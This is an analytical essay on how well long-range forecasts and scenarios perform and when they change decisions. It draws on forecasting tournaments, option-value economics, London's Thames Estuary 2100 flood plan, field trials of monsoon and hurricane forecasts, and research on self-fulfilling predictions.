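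Part of the disagreement is about which forecasters to count. A novelist who knew some chemistry is different from a professional speaker who predicts the future of every industry. The rest comes mostly from vague wording, as it did with the weather forecasts of 1964. When a prediction can be read generously or strictly, its score depends on which reading the grader chooses.

I doubt that better grading would settle it, because neither review had a baseline.

 

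A success rate of one in ten is very poor if informed people at the time gave each prediction an even chance, but impressive if they put the odds at fifty to one against. Kahn and Wiener's 45% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament recorded probabilities from the start. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, forecast events up to 2100. They read each other's arguments for several months and could revise their answers. At the end, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the median expert gave it 6%, a gap that the months of argument had done little to narrow.

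Nobody can score those answers yet, but the participants also made forecasts for the next few years. If the people with low estimates of extinction risk had done better on these short-term questions, a funder would have some reason to prefer their view of 2100. The institute published a check of this in 2025, when many of the short-term questions had closed.

Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

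The two groups were about equally accurate across all the early questions. The more accurate individuals' views on extinction did not differ noticeably from the others', so the check gave no reason to prefer 1% to 6%. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI count against their judgment of how fast it will advance, but someone can be wrong about the speed of AI and right about whether it will kill people, or the reverse.

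Among Tetlock's nuclear forecasters, specialists were more accurate than generalists over 25 years. In 1997 the specialists gave a lower chance of nuclear war in the next ten years than the generalists did, but the two groups gave almost the same chance over a century, 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that knowing which group has the better record does not help when their forecasts agree.

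### Which subjects stay predictable

Kahn and Wiener thought people could plan much further ahead for large, slow trends, as in city planning and the demand for recreation, than for international relations. The evidence supports them on population, since most of the adults of 2045 are already alive, and on carbon dioxide, which builds up gradually in the air. But the best long-range result so far comes from international security, the sort of subject they thought least suitable. Accuracy seems to depend less on the field than on how often the thing being forecast changes, how many routes lead to the change, and whether outsiders can see those routes.

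By those standards, a forecaster has a fair chance of correctly predicting which countries will have nuclear weapons in 2050, but would do little better than guessing which party will govern a closely divided democracy after two more elections. Forecasts about borders are somewhere in between. When Tetlock and colleagues extended their curves, forecasts about borders became no better than always saying 50% shortly after the fifty-year mark, while forecasts by specialists on nuclear weapons were still better than that after a hundred years. Each extended curve is based on three points, and 50% is a very easy baseline to beat for rare events, so these results are better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

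A smooth trend in energy use can mislead forecasters when people have strong reasons to change course. AI, by contrast, has progressed so fast that careful forecasters were clearly wrong within three years. The early grades of AI 2027's predictions cover a similarly short period. A funder should therefore be more sceptical of a forecast of AI in 2050 than of a population forecast for the same year, even if the same people make both.

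### A test that could change minds

A better study would record a baseline on the day it collected the forecasts, for example by extending each trend and by polling educated non-specialists. Forecasters would answer the same question at several lead times, so that differences in difficulty between questions could not be mistaken for the effect of time. They would also be able to give probabilities far below 10%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking first whether an event will ever happen, and then by what date it will be 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened.

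Regular scoring need not be expensive. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050, and he began grading them annually in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019). He is only one forecaster grading his own work, but most of the institutions that published forecasts for 2000 did not even grade their own.

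Choosing the questions is harder, because each side can accuse the other of picking easy or impossible ones. Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists take turns nominating questions and state beforehand what result they expect. In their hypothetical example, sceptics expect specialists to have no advantage beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and optimists expect an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. These advantages are effect sizes, which measure the gap between two groups relative to the usual spread of scores. The specialists on nuclear weapons had an advantage of 0.4.

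If both sides' expectations follow a normal curve, a new result of 0.4 would be about 800 times as likely on the optimists' view as on the sceptics'. A result of zero would be less than four times as likely on the sceptics' view as on the optimists', and a result of 0.1 would be almost equally likely on both. A clear success could therefore be much stronger evidence than a failure, which optimists could reasonably blame on a bad choice of subjects.

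Tetlock and colleagues have suggested a new tournament, running from 2024 to 2049, in which some generalists would get a checklist of the conditions for building a bomb, to test whether it could make them as accurate as specialists. The answers to the five-year questions would arrive long before 2049. But because the events are rare, a few dozen countries would again produce only a handful of cases, so the organisers would need hundreds of questions across many subjects to learn much from the first results.

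## Which choices cannot wait for better forecasts

Millner and Heyen's planner can adjust in every period, and can therefore wait for better forecasts. But people have to make some choices long before a good forecast is available.

Some of these choices are irreversible, as when a government floods a valley to make a reservoir. Others take a long time to carry out. If a flood barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, a forecast that arrives ten years before the flood is too late. Waiting can also remove an option. A city that lets developers fill the last suitable site with houses has in effect ruled out a barrier there, even if no one intended to.

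### Keeping an option open

Kenneth Arrow, the former weather officer, and Anthony Fisher studied choices like the one about the valley in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that if people will know more later, leaving the valley alone has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

Suppose building the reservoir now instead of in ten years would bring in an extra 5 million. After those ten years, the reservoir would be worth 100 million. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 40 million or 140 million, and in ten years the government will know which.

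A government that ignores what it could learn by waiting will value building now at 105 million, building in ten years at 100 million and never building at 90 million, so it will build now. But by waiting, it can keep the valley if the valley turns out to be worth 140 million and build the reservoir otherwise, a plan worth 120 million on average. The chance to learn therefore adds 20 million to the value of waiting, and economists call this added amount the quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since all these figures are averages.

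The argument for waiting applies only when the future is uncertain, a step is irreversible and people can learn more before taking it. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that spending can be irreversible too, for example on fishing boats that nobody can convert to another use. A town can't undo a flood, but it also can't recover the money it spends on a sea wall, so it can't decide whether to build on the basis of irreversibility alone. Waiting also gains nothing if people can learn only by acting, as when nobody can tell how a new kind of barrier performs until someone builds a small one.

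### When expecting to learn favours acting now

Arrow and Fisher's result may suggest that anyone who expects better information should hold back from irreversible steps. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) examined when this is true. In his models, people make a first choice, learn something about the future, and choose again while some uncertainty remains. He asked how the first choice changes if people expect to learn more before the second.

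If a choice is all-or-nothing and leaves nothing to decide later, expecting more information can only strengthen the case for waiting, because someone who has already committed cannot use it. Epstein got similar results for two less extreme cases. A planner who can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn them back will pave less now if they expect to learn more about what people need. A company that can order equipment now or at a higher price later will also order less now if it expects to learn more.

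Saving money gave a different result. Spending is irreversible because it leaves less for later, but someone who will soon learn the return on their savings may spend either more or less in the meantime. They have a reason to keep more money available until they know the return, but knowing it will also help them use their savings well, so they can afford to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on their relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly they dislike risk. The prospect of learning makes them save more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

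Expecting to learn more later can have only a small effect on what someone does now. Suppose someone has 100 to spread over three periods, and the savings they carry into the last period will either gain or lose 50%, with equal odds. With a relative risk aversion of 2, no discounting of the future and no other interest, they spend about 31.9 in the first period if they will learn the return before the second, and 31.7 if they won't.

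Epstein also considered a company that has to order machines before it hires workers. If it expects to know more about prices by the time it hires, it may order more machines or fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines. According to *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, a later article, the prospect of learning favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

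A coastal town that expects reliable storm warnings may reasonably allow more houses near the shore, because the people in them will have time to leave. The prospect of better forecasts is therefore a reason to keep an option open only if the town will use those forecasts to decide whether to take it.

### Foundations for a higher wall

The town's extendable sea wall, with its stronger foundations, is an option of this kind. Suppose a short-range forecast will always show correctly whether high seas are coming, in time to raise the wall. The town then pays 13 million for certain and has a 0.3 probability of paying another 14 million to raise the wall. The expected cost is 17.2 million, compared with 22 million for the ordinary low wall.

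The new option greatly reduces the value of long-range forecasts. All the figures in the table are in millions:

| | Low or high wall only | Extendable wall also available |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without a long-range forecast | 22 | 17.2 |
| Value of a perfect long-range forecast | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Value of one that is right 80% of the time | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Value of one that is right 70% of the time | 2.1 | 0 |

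With the extendable wall available, a forecast that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing because it can't change the town's choice. The extendable wall is cheapest whenever the probability of high seas is between about 12% and 86%, and the probability stays in that range whether the forecast is "high" or "low". A long-range forecast must be right at least 77% of the time to change the town's choice, up from 58% when the town had only two walls to choose from.

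The town should buy the strong foundations only if it also plans to pay for the short-range forecast. Without that forecast, it would have to either raise the wall regardless, for a total of 27 million, or leave it low, at an expected cost of 25 million. Both are worse than the ordinary low wall.

This is another way distant scenarios can be worth their cost. Suppose the town's engineers had considered only a low wall and a high one before somebody described the coast in 2100 under a much higher sea. If that description leads them to think of the foundations, it saves the town 4.8 million on average, even though it includes no probability and the sea may never rise that far. The town still has to believe that high seas are more than about 12% likely, but that is much easier to judge than whether the chance is 30% or 40%. The scenario saves nothing if the engineers would have thought of the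 foundations anyway.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has faced a similar problem on a much larger scale. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in the east of the city. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defences in England, closes the gates against dangerous tides. According to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), the barrier and its associated defences took 30 years to plan and build after a disastrous flood in 1953. The designers intended the barrier to last until 2030.

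Because a replacement could take just as long, the agency began planning for the rest of the century well before the barrier was due to wear out. It published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The planners used climate models and expert judgment to write several scenarios of sea-level rise. In the most extreme, known as H++, the highest water levels in the estuary rose by about 2.7 metres by 2100. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) summarises a later review of the plan, in which sea level rises by up to 1.15 metres by 2100 under a high climate change scenario.

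The planners did not choose a defence for the worst case and build it at once. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* describes their method as "adaptation pathways", in which a package of measures unfolds over time and planners can change course as they learn more. They assembled four such packages. The current timetable, from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, is roughly as follows:

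| Deadline | What the agency and its partners have to do |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some downstream defences by 30–60 cm, and choose what will happen to the barrier |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream defences by about 50 cm, and secure land for a new barrier |
| 2070 | Have the chosen option working, and raise downstream defences by another 100–150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream defences by another 50 cm |
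| 2120 | Have a barrier with a second set of gates and locks for ships |

The agency has seven options for 2070. It could improve the present barrier, with or without four areas of marsh to store flood water, or build a new one further downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three options have a second set of gates and locks, so that the barrier could close against many ordinary high tides without stopping ships. The agency thinks current projections can't justify these more expensive designs for 2070, but it expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first. It could add the second gates and locks to a new barrier later, much as the town could raise its wall.

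Raising the upstream walls, which is part of the near-term work, also gives engineers more time to maintain the barrier's gates. The agency closes the barrier when it expects water to come over those walls, so higher walls let it leave the gates open during more high tides. A programme of work on the estuary's defences has been under way since 2015, and ICE's *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)* puts its cost at £450 million.

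### What the agency watches

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that sea-level measurements, together with projections, help the agency judge when to raise the flood walls and when to build a major defence such as a new barrier. Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the number of people and homes at risk, and the condition of the defences. It updates the whole plan every ten years.

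The number of barrier closures is another signpost. Brand and Haigh, who describe a tool for projecting future closures, write that the average has to stay at or below 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. Closures first exceeded 50 in the winter of 2013–14, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014). That winter was extremely wet, so it was poor evidence of a lasting change. Starting a new barrier whenever one year's count passed 50 would risk a very expensive false alarm, but waiting for a clear trend would lose years of building time.

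The Environment Agency published its first full review of the plan in 2023. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brings the deadline for raising the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the future of the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Monitoring had shown that the sea was rising faster than before, but this was only part of the reason for the changes. Long-range projections also contributed to the earlier deadline for the upstream defences. According to the IET, a professional body for engineers, improved climate models had shown a greater risk of flooding and a need to raise those defences sooner. The agency moved the choice of barrier to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval.

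The scenarios seem to have influenced what the agency is prepared to build more than when it will build it. They gave the agency a reason to keep considering larger defences and to look for land before it knew which defence it would need. The agency says new projections may change the deadlines for raising the defences but not the required heights.

The agency has already learned more about its options by waiting. In 2012 it favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The review found that the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept all of them open and will reassess them by 2030. If it had committed to either favourite in 2012, it could not have used that finding. Still, nobody knows how London would have planned without the scenarios, and competent engineers might have reserved the land anyway.

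### What flexibility costs

The town pays an extra 3 million for the extendable wall's foundations, and there is a 70% chance it will never use them. If high seas were only 5% likely, the extendable wall would have an expected cost of 13.7 million, against 12 million for the ordinary low wall, so the town would be wrong to buy it. Paying for flexibility in every project would waste money on many of them.

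London's flexibility ties up land, because the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one. Demand for land in the estuary is very high. The agency has marked areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, and most of that land will probably never hold a barrier. Raising walls in stages also means builders have to work on the same riverbank more than once.

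### When the warning comes too late

A flexible plan works only if people can carry out the next step in time. If the town's short-range forecast comes too late for half of all high seas, and the town suffers the full 40 million of damage in those cases, the expected cost of the extendable wall rises from 17.2 to 21.1 million. That is only slightly less than the expected cost of the ordinary low wall. Long-range accuracy then regains most of its value. A perfect long-range forecast would be worth 6.6 million, and the 70% forecast, which had become worthless, would be worth 1.2 million.

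London may now have this problem. The agency had expected the present barrier to last until 2070, but in August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) covered a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates were closing more often than the agency had anticipated, and it expected 50 closures a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. The IET had earlier reported an estimate of £16 billion for the entire plan.

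If the work does take 30 years, it has to start by 2030 for a barrier to be ready in 2060. That start date is ten years before the agency's deadline for choosing a barrier. Work on a barrier for 2050 should have started in 2020. The agency may be able to build faster, or keep the old gates going longer by raising the upstream walls. It said publicly only that it was assessing its options. But the signposts have become worrying when it may already be too late to build a new barrier before it is needed.

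Starting early would also be expensive. At 3% interest, paying £20 billion twenty years sooner than necessary costs the equivalent of about £9 billion. A forecast made today that could show, more than 20 years ahead, whether the barrier's useful life will end in 2050 or 2070 would therefore be very valuable. Better forecasts of next week's tides would help the agency operate the gates but not decide when to replace them.

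The sea could also rise too fast for anyone to build defences in time. Lonsdale et al. (2008) studied how people might respond to a rise of 5 metres in the Thames Estuary over about a century. They thought such a rise would more plausibly take three or four centuries, but doubted that anyone would discuss decisions about events so far away. A rise of 5 metres in a century averages 1.5 metres over the 30 years it might take to build a barrier, which is more than the plan's high climate change scenario allows for the whole century.

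Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study by the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and the University of Bristol. The study projects a sea-level rise of 0.4–0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, but more than 15 metres by 2300 in a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that includes unstable ice sheets. The 2300 figure gives the agency a reason to monitor the ice sheets as well as the estuary, because by the time a collapse was clearly detectable in the Thames, it might be too late to build a defence. It is not a reason to change the height of a wall that London has to raise by 50 cm before 2050.

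## Whether forecasts and scenarios change decisions for the better

London used scenarios to make its flood plan, so nobody can compare that plan with the one it would have made without them. To find out whether forecasts and scenarios help, researchers need to compare many people who face similar decisions, some with the information and some without it. They also have to choose whether to measure use, actions or outcomes, because people may read a forecast without acting on it, or act on it and end up worse off.

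In 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning, according to a survey cited by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. The survey shows that the method was popular, and the Forecasting Research Institute's citations show that people noticed its work, but neither shows what anyone did differently as a result.

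Counting changed choices is better, but it can still make the worse of two forecasts look more useful. The forecast that is right 70% of the time makes the town with the sea wall switch to the high wall in 42% of cases, and the town gains 2.1 million on average. If the town followed the forecast that is right only 55% of the time, it would switch in 48% of cases, but about two-thirds of those switches would be mistakes, and it would lose 0.6 million on average.

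### Transport experts and their scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues studied choices. Before their work they could find only three experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgment, all of them with students. They ran workshops for three American transport agencies, which invited shippers, hauliers, planners and other experts to assess roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies told the experts that their assessments would inform real plans. In the first two workshops, the procedure was as follows:

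1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were.
2. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of several scenarios, with a similar mix of organisations in each group, and sent them a description of it.
3. Each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed it. The experts then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful.
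4. The experts answered the original questions again.
5. After lunch, the groups compared their results and looked for investments that were useful in most of the scenarios. The experts then answered the questions a third time.

At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, the experts changed 71% of their 404 judgments after working with a single scenario. Some changes affected only their confidence. When experts changed their judgment of an investment their group had found useful, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgments. For investments their group had found wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had started certain changed only 37% of their judgments.

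The study had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone who came. People who answer the same question twice in a week often give different answers, so we can't credit the scenarios with all of the 71%. The direction of the changes is better evidence, but the researchers used a group's votes to decide which investments were useful, then looked at whether members of the same group had become more favourable to them. An expert who came to favour a railway that morning, for any reason, would have made it more likely both to be classed as useful and to show a gain in support.

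The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. The 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure. After the experts saw several scenarios, the share of their answers favoring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favoring the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

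Phadnis and colleagues calculated that changes this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. They treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, so the true probability is probably higher. The shift is still large enough to take seriously, but it may not have been an improvement, since flexibility costs money, as the foundations of the extendable sea wall do. The experts were also not accountable for their advice, and the researchers did not track what the agencies later built.

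### Well-prepared companies and their profits

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, looked at company results instead. They invited 467 large European companies to a survey in autumn 2008 and got usable answers from 83. Managers answered 35 questions about how their company studied the future and 10 about how complex and changeable its market was. Rohrbeck and Kum used the answers to compare how much foresight each company had with how much it needed. They called companies "vigilant" if the two matched (36%) and "neurotic" if they had more foresight than they needed (16%), and the rest had too little.

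Seven years later they found profit figures for 70 of the companies. Vigilant companies made up 63% of those in the top fifth of their industries and 24% of those in the bottom fifth. The vigilant companies' average profitability was 16%, against an industry average of 12%. Compared with vigilant companies, profitability was 37% lower in companies that had been neurotic or slightly short of foresight, and 44% lower in those with a larger shortfall.

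Among the 42 companies with share prices to compare, the market value of the vigilant ones grew by 75% on average, compared with 25% for the whole group. The neurotic companies did worst, losing 6%. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that such companies may lack persistence or carry out their plans badly. The sample included few neurotic companies, so a couple of bad years at one of them could have changed their average a lot.

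None of this shows that foresight caused the profits, because the companies chose their own practices. Good managers might both study the future and run the business well. Rohrbeck and Kum tried to rule this out by looking at profits in 2008, and found that the most profitable companies that year were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. This counts against the idea that companies practice foresight only because they are already successful.

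Companies that do unusually badly or well in one year tend to move back toward their usual performance. Since the vigilant companies started lower, we would expect more of them to rise even if foresight did nothing, and 40% of them did move up a performance group, compared with 9% of the others. Recovery alone would not explain why they finished ahead, but the financial crisis makes 2008 a strange year to start the comparison from.

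A company in a calm, simple market counts as vigilant if it does almost nothing to study the future, so the profits of vigilant companies don't show how companies that invested heavily in foresight performed. Some of the original 83 companies dropped out of the results, and we can't assume they did as well as the rest.

Rohrbeck and Kum also counted any difference above 15% as significant, rather than using a standard test of statistical significance. If every company in two groups of 20 had an even chance of improving, the shares that improved would differ by at least 15 percentage points about 43% of the time. The study's main differences are larger than that, so luck probably doesn't fully explain them, but the 15% threshold does little to screen out differences caused by luck.

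Rohrbeck and Kum also used interviews and public documents to look for ways in which foresight had helped. One chemical supplier, for example, relied on graphite electrodes for 40% of its revenue and failed to see that they would become a cheap, standard product. But the researchers chose these companies because they fitted the expected pattern, and accept that the exercise could not be conclusive. The business school EDHEC is less careful in its summary, which quotes Rohrbeck as saying that the study "clearly demonstrates" large benefits to companies.

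### One monsoon forecast in 250 villages

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the forecast. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Telangana, a state in southern India where farmers must choose crops and land before they know when the monsoon will begin. In the past, a three-week delay in the monsoon cut rice yields there by 2.7–4.5% and cotton yields by 6.9–11.5%.

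J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes an experiment in 250 villages, with about five households in each. The researchers assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast, 50 an offer of insurance and 100 neither. In early May they asked the farmers when they expected the monsoon, then told those in the forecast villages that it would probably start between 11 and 19 June. They asked again a few weeks later and returned after the harvest.

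The trial covered every stage from belief to result. Farmers who got the forecast ended up with expectations 26% closer to the date on which the monsoon arrived than farmers in the comparison villages. What they did next depended on what they had expected before:

| Earlier expectation | What the forecast told them | Change in farm investment |
|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | The season would be worse than expected | Down by 0.08 standard deviations |
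| Average monsoon | The season would be as expected | None |
| Late monsoon | The season would be better than expected | Up by 0.31 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how much farmers usually differ from one another. The fall of 0.08 could easily be chance, but the rise of 0.31 almost certainly isn't. J-PAL adds that farmers who had expected a late monsoon planted 21% more land and were 36% more likely to grow a crop for sale, while those who had expected an early one planted 22% less land. Good information made some farmers invest more and others less, so average investment would have hidden much of this.

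The evidence that farmers who received forecasts ended up better off is weaker. In the forecast villages, the value of food eaten per person rose by 7%, and an index of household welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, but both results are only barely statistically significant. The effect on profits is harder to judge because severe floods hit many villages in July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, profits rose by about $493 for those who had expected a late monsoon and fell by about $341 for those who had expected an early one, but these estimates are imprecise. Leaving out flooded farmers may also distort the comparison, since farmers who had planted more land had more to lose in a flood.

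The forecast was also right in the year of the trial. In tests on the past fifty years it was right about 73% of the time, so farmers who rely on it every year will sometimes plant for the wrong season. If a wrong forecast did as much harm as a right one did good, the average benefit would be 46% of the benefit in a year when the forecast is right. The trial had hundreds of households but covered only one monsoon, so it could not measure the effect of a wrong forecast.

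### What better hurricane forecasts save

Withholding hurricane forecasts from some counties as an experiment would be unethical, so Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, used forecast errors instead. They collected county-level forecasts for the 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022, and compared places that had similar wind and rain but different forecasts.

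The forecasts affected decisions. A county forecast to have hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection before the storm than one forecast to have weaker winds. When forecasters underestimated the wind speed by 10 metres per second, damage in a county was about $220 million higher than with a perfect forecast, and federal recovery spending was $20 million higher.

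To value better hurricane forecasts, Molina and Rudik estimated how costs rise with the square of the forecast error. Under that relationship, halving the typical error removes three-quarters of the cost of errors. What people fail to protect shows up later as damage, so Molina and Rudik did not need to observe every sandbag and evacuation. They concluded that improvements since 2007 had cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane, which is more than the federal government spent on all weather forecasting in 2015.

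The conclusion that forecasts help is more secure than the exact figure. An earlier version, *The Social Value of Predicting Hurricanes*, put the saving since 2009 at 5% of costs, or hundreds of millions of dollars per hurricane. In a later version, Molina and Rudik estimated 19% and $5 billion, and their February 2026 revision kept the percentage but lowered the amount to $2 billion. They also had no data on storm surge, the seawater a hurricane pushes ashore, and relied on wind speed to capture some of its effect. America's weather agency, which issues the forecasts, funded the work.

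These forecasts came out only days before the storms. Molina and Rudik mention a 2024 study by Lemoine and Kapnick of forecasts issued once a year for the whole hurricane season. Traders in options, contracts whose prices depend partly on how risky investors think a company is, seemed to ignore these seasonal forecasts. The forecasts may contain too little information to be worth trading on, or investors may be overlooking something useful. Either way, a few months of extra lead time seem to have made a forecast much less influential.

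### Choices with longer horizons

Burlig and colleagues call their monsoon forecast "long-range", which is reasonable for a farmer, but it arrived only about 40 days ahead. The most closely related experiments with longer horizons are about houses and pensions.

*Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, run with the American property website Redfin, on whether information about flood risk affects home buyers. According to the Press Herald, the experiment lasted three months and covered 17.5 million users, half of whom saw detailed flood probabilities for each home. Showing this information lowered the prices of 8,150 high-risk homes by about $7,000 each, or roughly 1%. Redfin says bidding changed only among people who had already been looking at homes with severe or extreme risk.

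People keep houses for years, so buying one is closer to a long-range decision than choosing a crop. But the researchers measured what people bought, not what floods later cost them. If one buyer avoids a risky house, somebody else will probably buy it for less, and the same house will still flood. The information may have given buyers a fairer price without reducing flood damage, unless lower prices eventually discourage building in such places.

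Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2012), in *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?*, studied an even longer horizon. In an experiment with nearly 17,000 University of Minnesota employees, they tested projections of the extra retirement income employees could expect if they saved more. They report a modest increase in saving at low cost. For a worker in their thirties, such a projection extends three decades ahead and is conditional on how much the worker saves.

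The employees saved different amounts depending on the assumptions behind the projections. Someone making projections can therefore change how much people save by assuming a high rate of return, without knowing anything more about future returns. The researchers did not follow the employees into retirement, so they could not see who retired comfortably. Saving more isn't always better, since a family with expensive debts may be better off paying those first.

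The studies leave large gaps:

| Study | Changed choices | Better results |
|---|---|---|
| Phadnis and colleagues | Yes, but only recommendations, with no control group | No evidence |
| Rohrbeck and Kum | Selected examples | A correlation |
| Burlig and colleagues | Yes, in a randomised trial | Yes, in one season |
| Molina and Rudik | Yes, in federal spending | Yes, estimated from forecast errors |
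| Fairweather and colleagues | Yes, in an experiment | No evidence |
| Goda and colleagues | Yes, in an experiment | No evidence |

Researchers do not seem to have published a trial that compared organisations given long-range forecasts with organisations not given them, ten years or more later. One may exist in a field such as health or pensions, where researchers sometimes follow people for decades. So far, the good evidence that forecasts improve results comes from weather forecasts made days or weeks ahead.

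### How vivid detail misleads

Forecasts and scenarios can also do harm. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

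The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Using these estimates, a government that took precautions against any risk above 0.3% would have acted on the combined event and ignored the suspension alone. The analysts probably found the suspension easier to believe once they had a reason for it, and scenario writers routinely supply such reasons.

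Merely imagining an event can have a similar effect. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American election thought his victory more likely than did people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter asked some homeowners to picture themselves enjoying cable television, and gave others ordinary information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

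Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but trying to imagine one that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about vague symptoms that were difficult to imagine thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had not tried to imagine it. If this applies to scenarios, readers may worry too much about a dramatic flood and too little about a slow loss of groundwater. These experiments were small, and psychologists have failed to repeat many findings from that period, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

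The port workshop may provide a more realistic example. Each expert worked with a randomly assigned scenario, and a description of a scenario is not evidence that it will happen. Yet the experts tended to move towards the investments that suited their scenario. Some may have learned something real, such as a use for a railway that they had not thought of. But if a different assignment would have produced different advice about the next 30 years, the advice depended partly on chance.

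### Forecasts that change what they predict

Many long-range forecasts are about things that people can influence, such as energy use, arms races and new technology. Unlike a hurricane forecast, such a forecast may come true or fail because people respond to it.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the first possibility in 1948. A sound bank can fail if enough of its customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Suppose that a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.9 points. If *p* is the published probability, the true one becomes

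$$g(p)=0.05+0.9p$$

A forecast of 20% raises the chance of failure to 23%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance of failure it creates. A forecaster who aims for accuracy and accounts for the customers' reaction would therefore publish 50%, making the bank ten times as likely to fail as before.

Warnings often have the opposite effect. Suppose a region has a 60% chance of a water shortage if nobody does anything, and people respond to a forecast by repairing pipes and using less water. If a forecast of *p* lowers the true probability to 0.6 − 0.5*p*, a forecast of 60% lowers it to 30%. Most such regions will then avoid a shortage and the forecaster will look too gloomy, but the forecast may have done more good than one of 40%, which would have been accurate. Economists have known since the 1950s that a forecaster can often find a figure that stays correct after people react to it, but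 these examples show that this figure isn't necessarily the one that helps people most.

A better statement would be that there is a 60% chance of a shortage if nobody saves water. This conditional forecast stays true even if people respond, but once they do, nobody can check it directly. Juliette Kayyem, a former American homeland security official, told the conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School that she judges disaster management by the harm it avoids. If 4,000 people die in a disaster that could have killed 100,000, she counts the 96,000 avoided deaths as the success. Avoided harm is also the right measure of a warning, but measuring it requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the warning.

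A self-fulfilling forecast can also be useful. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip companies and their suppliers came to plan around that rate. Each could invest in the next generation of chips with some confidence that the others would be ready for it, so the forecast probably helped bring about the progress it described. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of Moore's foresight than it would be if nobody had acted on it.

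### Several scenarios at once

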